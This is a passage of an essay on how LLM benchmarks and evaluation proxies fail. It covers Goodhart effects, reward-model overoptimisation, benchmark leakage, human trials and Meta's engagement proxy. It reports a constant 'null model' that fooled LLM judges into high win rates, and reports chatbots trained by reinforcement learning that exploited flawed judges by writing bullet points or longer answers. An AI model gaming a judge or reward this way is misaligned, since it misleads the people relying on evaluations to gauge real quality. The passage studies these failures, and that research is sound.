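gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If quality and scoring error have equal variances, a model that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. A higher score still indicates a better model, and something else must go wrong for quality to fall as the score rises. For instance, a judge trained on answers of up to 500 words may have learned to score longer answers higher, and then be given answers of 3,000 words.

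Gao, Schulman and Hilton name these effects using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Noise produces regressional Goodhart, and scores outside the familiar range produce extremal Goodhart. The word-counting judge is a case of causal Goodhart. In adversarial Goodhart, the model manipulates the measure.

Benchmarks lose their value when developers deliberately game them, select among many model variants by score, or train on the score, and when test questions leak into training data. Only gaming requires bad intentions, so a developer who just wants to learn which model is better still has to worry about the other three.

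### A constant answer with a winning score

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that returned the same text for every instruction. Human raters would have given it a win rate of zero. The LLM judge gave it a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, where the best verified model had 57.5%. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the leading model's 82.6, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified score was 8.96.

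The null model's raw win rate was 76.9%, and AlpacaEval's correction for length raised it further because the model's text was short. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't have helped, since Zheng and colleagues prepared the text without using them.

The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so these scores don't show how easy it is to fool a current judge. Anyone who read a few outputs would have noticed the trick, although Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheater could write something subtler. The same trick fails on AlignEval, where a model that always picks the first answer gets a kappa of about 0.

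### Training a model only to judge

AlignEval has a different weakness, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning a model as a judge could raise its AlignEval rank without making its own answers meaningfully better. They recommend the benchmark for benign evaluators, who want to understand a model, not inflate its score.

The small Pythia model that learned to check Hamiltonian cycles but never to write one shows that such a split is possible. The results of two studies of larger models are more mixed. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 32B Base mainly to judge answers. On general benchmarks, including two that test open-ended answers, the trained model did about as well as Qwen's own chat version. The paper concludes that learning to judge improves general ability. But a base model has had little practice in answering requests, so almost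 any good fine-tuning would help it, and would help it more than a finished chatbot.

Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, took a model that could already solve hard mathematics problems and trained it first to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then to produce solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition was 85.7% at the start, 87.0% after the judging stage and 89.0% after both stages. The AIME has 30 problems, so the judging stage added less than half a problem. Duo and colleagues describe judging as "a prerequisite but not a substitute" for training on the task itself.

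Neither study used AlignEval. A direct test would be to fine-tune a finished chatbot as a judge, measure how much its AlignEval score rises, and have people compare its answers from before and after the fine-tuning. Until someone runs this test, a developer should be suspicious of a high AlignEval rank for any model with judging examples in its training data, even if nobody added them to raise the score.

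Adding IFEval to the ranking helps only partly, because a program that checks formatting rules can also serve as a training reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train a small model on pairs of formatting rules. When one rule was much easier than the other and the model received half the reward for following just one, it sometimes learned only the easier rule.

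### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Selection can distort a ranking even when people do the rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best result. Meta tested as many as 27 in one month before it released Llama 4. The best of 27 scores will be too high partly by chance, and the winning variant may also lead because it has traits that appeal to Arena's voters but to few other people.

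Companies also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, and raising the share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Singh and colleagues call this overfitting to Arena. The experiment alone doesn't establish that, because Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena users, and training on similar prompts may make a model more useful to them. It does show that a company can raise its benchmark score a lot by training on similar requests, though a nurse or an accountant might not notice any improvement. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, along with Cohere's own submissions to Arena.

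Arena's operators publicly rejected the charge of unfairness. They invited all developers to submit more models and argued that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to run more tests. That is a reasonable answer about fairness, but if every company tested 27 variants and published the best, all the published scores would still be inflated. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every result permanently and limit each company to, for example, three variants at a time.

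A high ranking can mislead users if it belongs to a different version of the model from the one they can get, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for the model, enough for second place, but Arena voters had rated an experimental chat version that Meta hadn't released. Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. When they added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

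### When the proxy reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a model is optimized harder against a proxy. They studied reward models, which predict human preferences and which developers use to train chatbots. Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the "gold" reward, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models were trained on those labels to imitate it. The smaller models' scores were the proxy reward.

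The simplest way to use a proxy is best-of-n sampling. A chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The larger n is, the further the chosen answers move from what the chatbot would normally write. KL divergence measures this distance between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed the curve

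R(d) = d(a − bd),

where a and b depend on the proxy and R = 0 is the original chatbot's average. Take a = 1 and b = 0.1. The gold reward rises to 2.5 at d = 5, then falls, and is back to zero at d = 10. Any further optimisation makes the answers worse than if nobody had used the proxy at all. The proxy reward keeps going up in the meantime, so a developer who watches only that number sees steady progress.

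With these round values, chosen for easy arithmetic, reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. A worse proxy has a larger b, and with b = 0.25 the peak comes at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers. In the experiments, b shrank smoothly as the proxy models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then tested it on up to 60,000, so it was a prediction about results they had not yet seen.

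Reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself so that it writes answers the proxy likes, gave a similar rise and fall:

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

with different values of a and b. A common safeguard penalises the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty worked only like stopping early, and didn't give better answers at the same distance. More preference data did help, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

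The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much tuning a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

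σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise this limit, not further optimisation, and the gains are slow. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

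In both the 2022 and 2026 experiments, a reward model supplied the "true" quality scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that real labels can also differ from what people want, which their set-up leaves out. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

An engineer who chooses once among twenty versions is near the start of such a curve. A team that chooses a winner every week and builds the next twenty versions from it moves further along, even if nobody trains directly on the benchmark.

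### Whether reward-model benchmarks predict training results

Like AlignEval, benchmarks for reward models score choices among stored answers. Researchers can train chatbots with different reward models and check whether the reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better chatbots. This is the closest available test of whether a ranking still holds after optimisation.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that whether benchmark scores predict quality in deployment depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer among four. They used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following, and the correlation between benchmark scores and test results was 0.87.

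Malik and colleagues then trained the chatbot Tulu 3 8B by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor chatbots, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse chatbots. These reward models came from a different line of models than the chatbot, or had learned from different prompts than those used to train it. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

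The KL formula helps explain the contrast. Best-of-16 sampling gives d ≈ 1.35, and the original chatbot could easily have written every answer it selects. Reinforcement learning can move the chatbot much further from the original, so that it produces answers unlike any in the benchmark.

Other studies also find that reward model scores are weak predictors of training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse chatbots after training. Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for individual users' preferences, predicted training results better than two alternatives,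 but its rank correlation was only 0.37. The paper's rank correlations are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that it compared only six reward models, so 0.37 is a very rough estimate.

Part of the explanation may be that judges can be right for bad reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judges that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer:

| | Qwen3 14B | RRM 32B |
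|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Chatbot trained with this judge | kept improving | collapsed |

In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because it uses bullet points. The judge gets full marks for this choice when tested on stored answers, but a chatbot trained with it can learn to write bullet points and stop being kind. The reward rose steadily for both chatbots, even though one was getting worse.

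Two judges are too few to establish a general rule. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether other judges' reasons matched them, so it is unsurprising that it had the fewest unsound reasons of all the judges tested. But Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give sound reasons, and the chatbots trained with those judges improved more.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar failure. A 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to push a chatbot towards longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept the length much more stable. The researchers conclude that whether a reward model has weaknesses a chatbot can exploit matters more than its RewardBench score.

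Accuracy also treats all errors alike, and Shang and colleagues prove that some do no harm. If a reward model misjudges an answer that the chatbot almost never writes, training hardly changes. Some errors even help. Suppose a chatbot often writes a mediocre answer worth 0.8 and very rarely an excellent one worth 1. With accurate rewards, it may keep favoring the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 steers the chatbot away from it, so it finds the excellent one sooner. Shang and colleagues built an accuracy measure that discounts errors that are probably harmless. It usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but still not well.

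A judge's verdicts can also be accurate but too coarse for training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts on medical and scientific answers with scores from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the scores were less accurate in all four settings, but training on them produced the better chatbot in seven of eight comparisons. Finer scores separate answers that a true-or-false verdict treats as equal, which gives the chatbot more to learn from. Most of the differences were small, and the chatbots were graded by a larger model from the same family as the judge.

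For a developer with a narrow purpose, a benchmark closer to the intended use can better predict performance. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained chatbots with 17 reward models and tested them on cultural tasks. A general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%.

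Malik, Shang, Zhang and their colleagues all scored the trained chatbots with other benchmarks or models. Their results show that one proxy can fail to predict another after training. The proxies could track users' opinions more or less closely than they track each other.

### Leaked questions and the end of SWE-bench Verified

A model can also score high because its training data included the benchmark's questions, or even the answers. This can happen by accident, since developers train on huge amounts of web text, which can include public benchmarks. It distorts a ranking whenever some models were trained on more of the test than others.

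The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark that OpenAI introduced in August 2024 as a more reliable test of coding ability. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured the abilities of the strongest models. Ganhotra (2026) summarises OpenAI's reasons in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Some tests rejected correct fixes that didn't use a particular function name, and others checked for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. The tasks had also been public for so long that a high score might reflect memorisation more than skill.

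Bad tests and leaks make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't state, a programmer who reads only the description can't guess it, but a model that has seen the original fix may have memorised it. The test then passes a model that memorised the solution while failing one that solved the problem as described.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after an audit found about 30% of its public tasks broken. By then the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If models can't pass broken tasks legitimately, a score above about 70% must include passes obtained another way, such as by memorising fixes. But some of the broken tasks may have been too easy to pass, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't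 tell which ones were.

Older coding tests show a similar pattern. Ganhotra cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found that models' performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the questions most and least similar to their training data. Some of that difference may arise because common questions are also easier.

Companies know about the problem but still publish the scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launch in April 2026 included a SWE-Bench Pro result with a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". AlignEval is also public, so its stored answers and labels could end up in training data.

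Private tests are harder to leak, but outsiders have to take the scores on trust. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for its predecessor, without disclosing the tasks or how it had checked them. That score may be the most informative number in the announcement for OpenAI's own engineers, but customers cannot check it. Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including those from private tests, come with a record of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed and how they looked for leaks.

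## Randomised experiments with users

Benchmark scores and Arena votes rate a model's answers, but they don't measure what people do with those answers, such as whether a patient goes to hospital or a programmer finishes sooner. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning people to different models and comparing their outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if one group does better by more than chance would plausibly explain, the model is the likely cause.

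### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

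In 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group, the control, searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models:

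| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using the models named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

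Part of the problem was that users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, though seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Small differences in wording could also change the models' advice. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

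Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

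Simulated patients were little better at predicting real users' results. The researchers had an LLM play the patient in 300 conversations. It chose the best response 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results. Its answers also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about the best response. Where simulated patients chose the best response 10 percentage points more often, real users did so only about 2 or 3 points more often. How often simulated patients named a relevant condition had no relationship to how often real users did.

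These comparisons are across scenarios, so they show that exam scores poorly predict where users will go wrong. Three models are too few to test whether a benchmark ranks models correctly, but the trial's results on that point aren't encouraging. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions on its own, Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed the most relevant conditions on average, though the last two leads are within the margins of error. When choosing a response on their own, the models were up to 16 points apart, but none of the three groups of users differed detectably from the control group.

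The participants weren't ill, and people with real symptoms may describe them differently. The models were also from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people who use them will do better.

Newer models may not give better advice on their own. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer versions. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time.

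A chatbot that asks better questions can help with the missing symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google experiment that ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. It randomly assigned 13,917 people with symptoms of their own to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. One chatbot let the user lead, while the other four were told to draw out more information. A chatbot counted as accurate if its five suggested diagnoses included the one a clinician had given, and those four were about 28% more accurate on average.

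An exam that supplies every symptom would not have shown this difference, because the chatbot would have had nothing to ask. But only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not whether users understood it or acted sensibly on it.

Medical training seems to help people use a chatbot well. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with an LLM found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which findings matter and can recognise a plausible diagnosis. A benchmark that predicts how useful a model will be to them could therefore fail to predict how useful it will be to the general public.

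### Programmers with seven assistants

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more models than the medical trial did. The researchers chose them for their different scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short, self-contained programming problems with automatic tests. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some programmers worked without AI, and the rest had one of seven assistants, which either completed code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

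Three of the models appeared in both forms, autocomplete and chat. They are listed here from the lowest benchmark score to the highest:

| Model | Time per task compared with no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds more | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds less | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 5.1 |

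The models' ranking on HumanEval matched their ranking by time saved. The savings are large relative to the roughly 400 seconds per task that programmers took without AI, but only the saving from GPT-3.5 is statistically clear. No assistant detectably increased the number of tasks people completed in the session.

The direction of a benchmark gap predicted differences in users' speed better than its size did. Among the chat assistants, CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than CodeLlama 7B, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster. Users of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly in speed, though the GPT-4o group took part later and so wasn't randomised with the others.

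Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may bring no practical benefit. Their data are consistent with that idea but too limited to establish it. Each assistant had only about 25 to 35 users, and the 95% interval for GPT-3.5's advantage over CodeLlama 34B runs from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. The true advantage could be as large as the difference between the two CodeLlama models.

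HumanEval also predicted the assistants' usefulness well, even though it tests a kind of task they seemed not to help with. The assistants cut the time people needed for data manipulation by 26.3%, but added 11.4% to the time for algorithm problems, which came from HumanEval. These figures are only suggestive, because each type of task had few participants. If they are right, HumanEval worked as a measure of general coding ability, much as IFEval's word limits and comma bans seem to reflect a general ability to follow instructions.

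The programmers' preferences were a worse guide to how fast they worked than the benchmark was. They accepted the fewest suggestions from CodeLlama 34B and rated it the least helpful, even though they finished tasks faster with it than with CodeLlama 7B. Users complained that the 34B model's suggestions ignored the rest of their code and that its chat replies were slow, taking about 10 seconds instead of 5. A team that went by acceptance rates or ratings would have chosen the smaller model, which saved no time. With only three models, this result could be due to chance, but it is reason to doubt that human votes are always a better standard than an automatic score.

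Speed on short tasks is a proxy too. Reiter's *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* lists qualities that even a realistic coding benchmark leaves out, including whether the code is secure, runs fast and is easy for others to maintain. The RealHumanEval experiment didn't measure these either.

### Why gaps between models shrink

Users' own knowledge can improve on a weak model's answers or worsen a strong model's. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people discuss multiple-choice questions with an LLM before answering. The 396 questions came from MMLU, a standard benchmark, and covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. A model's accuracy when answering alone did not predict the accuracy of the people using it.

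Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed answers from 667 of these people. On their own, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by an estimated 16. The gap between the models was 32 points when they answered alone but about 8 points when people worked with them, and the margins of error for the two gains overlap.

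People improved with Llama's help even though the model was worse than they were. They would have done worse if they had copied its answers, but they could ask it to explain a formula, notice a mistake and keep their own answer when they trusted that more. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone.

Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older experiment in which people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. A model's own accuracy is therefore probably a better guide for a product that gives one-way advice than for a chatbot.

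Simulated users may be more useful than the medical trial suggests if researchers train them on real conversations. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a simulator on part of their data, and its correlation with real users' accuracy on new questions rose by more than 20 points. The simulated patients in the medical trial had only a prompt telling them how to act. However, developers still have to run an experiment with people before they can train a simulator this way.

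The contrast between a model's own results and its users' results can be even sharper in professional work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with none. Experts graded the results on a seven-point scale. On writing and analysis tasks, the models' own work improved by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged above 6. People averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used. They improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse.

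Newer models saved people time, about 8% for each year of progress. The pay may partly explain why the quality of their work didn't also improve. Any grade of 5 or more doubled a participant's pay, so raising a 5 to a 6 earned nothing extra, while finishing early left time for other paid work. Better models did improve quality in an earlier experiment with 300 translators (Merali, 2024), where a tenfold increase in computing power raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and speed by 12.3%.

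A large benchmark gap between models can therefore mean only a small gain for users, or faster work of no better quality. Merali's participants used a plain chatbot with few tools. When an AI agent does a whole task alone, a person has fewer chances to improve or spoil the result, so the agent's benchmark score alone may be more informative to a developer.

### Predicting A/B tests at Meta

Trials with set tasks can compare only a few models. A company with a live product can compare many more by running A/B tests, each of which measures how a new version changes users' behaviour. If the company also scored each version before testing it, it can check whether changes in the score predict changes in behaviour, a property called trial-level surrogacy.

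Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this at Meta with 489 comparisons from 27 A/B tests of a deployed assistant. Each compares a candidate version with its control. Some candidates were checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and others differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. An A/B test takes seven days and the teams have more candidates than test slots, so Meta wants to know which are worth testing.

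Its proxy works in four steps:

1. A language model learns from logged conversations to predict whether a user will come back and start a new session within six hours. Li and colleagues call it the engagement classifier.
2. The candidate and the control both respond to the same 4,832 cases from past conversations.
3. The classifier scores every response. The candidate's average minus the control's is the raw score.
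4. A calibration map turns the raw score and some other facts about the candidate into a predicted change in engagement.

The map is a weighted sum of four features:

predicted change = d × (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄).

Each z is something Meta knows before the A/B test, each β is a weight learned from earlier tests, and d adjusts for how long the test runs. One feature is the raw score. Another is whether the candidate's model tier, a rough class of capability, is higher than, lower than or the same as the control's. Li and colleagues then froze the map's weights for all later tests, which prevented them from adjusting the weights to match results they already knew.

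### Three links that must hold

The proxy can work only if the classifier's training label, a return within six hours, represents the outcome that matters, engagement over seven days. If people mostly come back quickly because the first answer failed, even a classifier that predicts returns perfectly will favour bad answers.

The classifier must also respond to how new versions differ from old ones. It was trained on earlier versions' responses to real users. If a new version writes in a style those versions never used, the classifier's scores may be wrong, even if they are accurate on old conversations.

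The test cases and the calibration have to preserve the differences that real users would experience. A version that is much better at long, complicated requests will seem no better than others on a test suite of greetings and simple questions.

Li and colleagues stress that improving the last link cannot repair a failure in the first two. They tested only the whole chain, not the first two links separately. When the proxy is right, either the links held well enough for that comparison or their errors cancelled out.

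They tested having an LLM choose the cases by picking moments in past conversations where a strong assistant and a weak one would probably respond differently. With 100 cases, this raised the proxy's F1, the accuracy measure explained below, from 32.4% to 66.3%. The advantage mostly disappeared with 1,000 cases or more.

Continuing each conversation with a simulated user also seemed to help. Using 250 chosen cases with three extra turns gave 79.8%, compared with 77.6% for all 5,000 cases without extra turns. But the researchers picked the best settings on the same data they used to score them. In a broader check, the gain from extra turns was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so it may not be real.

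### What counts as a correct call

The proxy's predictions and the A/B results both have a margin of error. An A/B test has a clear result if the 95% confidence interval for the change in engagement lies entirely above or entirely below zero. Otherwise the result is unresolved.

The proxy's interval comes from recalculating the prediction 10,000 times, each time on 4,832 cases drawn at random from the suite with repeats allowed. The proxy predicts a direction, up or down, if the whole interval lies on one side of zero, and abstains otherwise.

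A call is correct if the A/B test has a clear result in the same direction. A wrong-direction call predicts a rise when engagement clearly fell, or the reverse. The proxy can also make a call where the A/B result is unresolved, or abstain where it is clear. Precision is the share of calls that are correct, and recall is the share of clear A/B results that the proxy called correctly. F1 combines them:

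F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + clear A/B results).

The main test covers 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests that ran after the freeze. The calibrated proxy made 75 calls, 68 comparisons had clear results, and 58 calls were correct. So precision was 77.3%, recall was 85.3%, and

F1 = 2 × 58 / (75 + 68) = 81.1%.

F1 penalises predicting the wrong winner no more than predicting a winner when the experiment found no clear one. Predicting the wrong winner is much worse in practice, because a team could drop a version that users prefer and release one that drives them away. Li and colleagues therefore count predictions of the wrong winner separately.

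### Where the improvement comes from

The raw score had an F1 of only 34.3% on the same comparisons, with 31 wrong-direction calls. The calibrated proxy had none. Splitting the comparisons by tier shows where this improvement comes from:

| Comparisons | Score | Calls | Clear A/B results | Correct calls | Wrong-direction calls | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Raw | 72 | 68 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
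| All 113 | Calibrated | 75 | 68 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 across tiers | Raw | 32 | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| 35 across tiers | Calibrated | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Raw | 40 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 within a tier | Calibrated | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

Calibration added 34 correct calls, 32 for comparisons across tiers and two for comparisons within a tier. When the researchers repeatedly resampled whole experiments, the gain in F1 within a tier ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so calibration may not help there.

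An earlier batch of 90 comparisons, also from after the freeze, shows how the map corrects the raw score. In all 22 of the batch's comparisons across tiers, the classifier predicted a rise in engagement, but engagement fell. The calibrated proxy predicted the direction correctly in all 22, but so did a version that used only the tier, so Meta could have predicted the direction of those results without scoring any answers.

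In the 14 experiments before these two batches, 57 of the raw score's 64 predictions across tiers were correct, compared with 1 of 54 in the two later batches. The older data did contain a warning. Among the eight highest raw scores, six of the seven predictions across tiers were in the wrong direction and none was correct. A developer who checked only the overall record would have missed this and trusted the score.

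The classifier does help on other data. On 84 older comparisons that Li and colleagues held out from fitting, the tier alone reached an F1 of 48.2%, the classifier alone 63.9%, the two together 77.7%, and the full proxy 87.3%.

The results within a tier matter most for the engineer with twenty versions of one model. Across both later batches, the proxy made 54 calls within a tier, and fewer than half of them (25) matched a clear A/B result. The other 29 were on comparisons that the A/B test couldn't resolve, though some may have been right about effects too small for the test to detect. None of the 54 was clearly wrong, so the proxy is useful for deciding what to test first. Meta uses it mainly to choose among checkpoints and system prompts, and most of those comparisons are within a tier.

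### Other automatic evaluators

Meta's teams also use other automatic evaluators, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks. Li and colleagues compared five of them with the proxy on a separate set of 157 comparisons from seven experiments:

| Evaluator | F1 |
|---|---|
| Calibrated proxy | 72.4% |
| Raw classifier score | 55.0% |
| Best of the five others | 46.7% |
| Second | 45.8% |
| Third | 43.9% |
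| Fourth | 16.7% |
| Fifth | 0.0% |

These are poor results for evaluators that teams rely on. As a rough baseline, guessing the direction at random gave an F1 of 41.0% on the 286 comparisons from before the two later batches, though those comparisons had a different mix of results.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the five because the calibrated proxy used past A/B results and each version's tier, while the five had no such calibration. Comparing them with the raw classifier score is fairer, and its 8.3-point lead over the best of them could be due to chance. An LLM judge with the same calibration might do about as well as Meta's proxy, but Li and colleagues didn't test one. The figures for the top two of the five are also approximate, because software read them from screenshots.

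### How far to trust the result

Every prediction was made before users saw the version in question, which is much stronger evidence than a formula fitted to known results. But Li and colleagues assembled the results and chose how to analyse them, including the split by tier, after the outcomes were known, so they could have picked an analysis that favoured their method. The split by tier instead makes the method look weaker, because it shows that calibration adds little within a tier. The main test also includes every eligible comparison in its batch.

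The 113 comparisons are also less evidence than they seem, because many share a control group. Three of the eight experiments contributed only one comparison each. When each experiment gets equal weight, the calibrated proxy's F1 falls from 81.1% to 63.0%, and the raw score's from 34.3% to 16.0%.

Outsiders can't repeat the test because Meta withholds the weights and doesn't fully identify two of the four features, although the paper's supplement mentions formatting density and output length. The data also cover only versions that a team thought worth an A/B test, so they can't show how often the proxy would have rejected a good version before user testing.

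Even a perfect prediction of engagement wouldn't show whether users were better off. Li and colleagues distinguish engagement from user welfare, warn that tuning an assistant for engagement could reward needlessly long conversations, and advise against using the proxy to approve a release. A/B tests have the same weakness when they measure the wrong thing. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update soon after releasing it, even though the update had passed its A/B tests.

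## Released models compared with their pre-release tests

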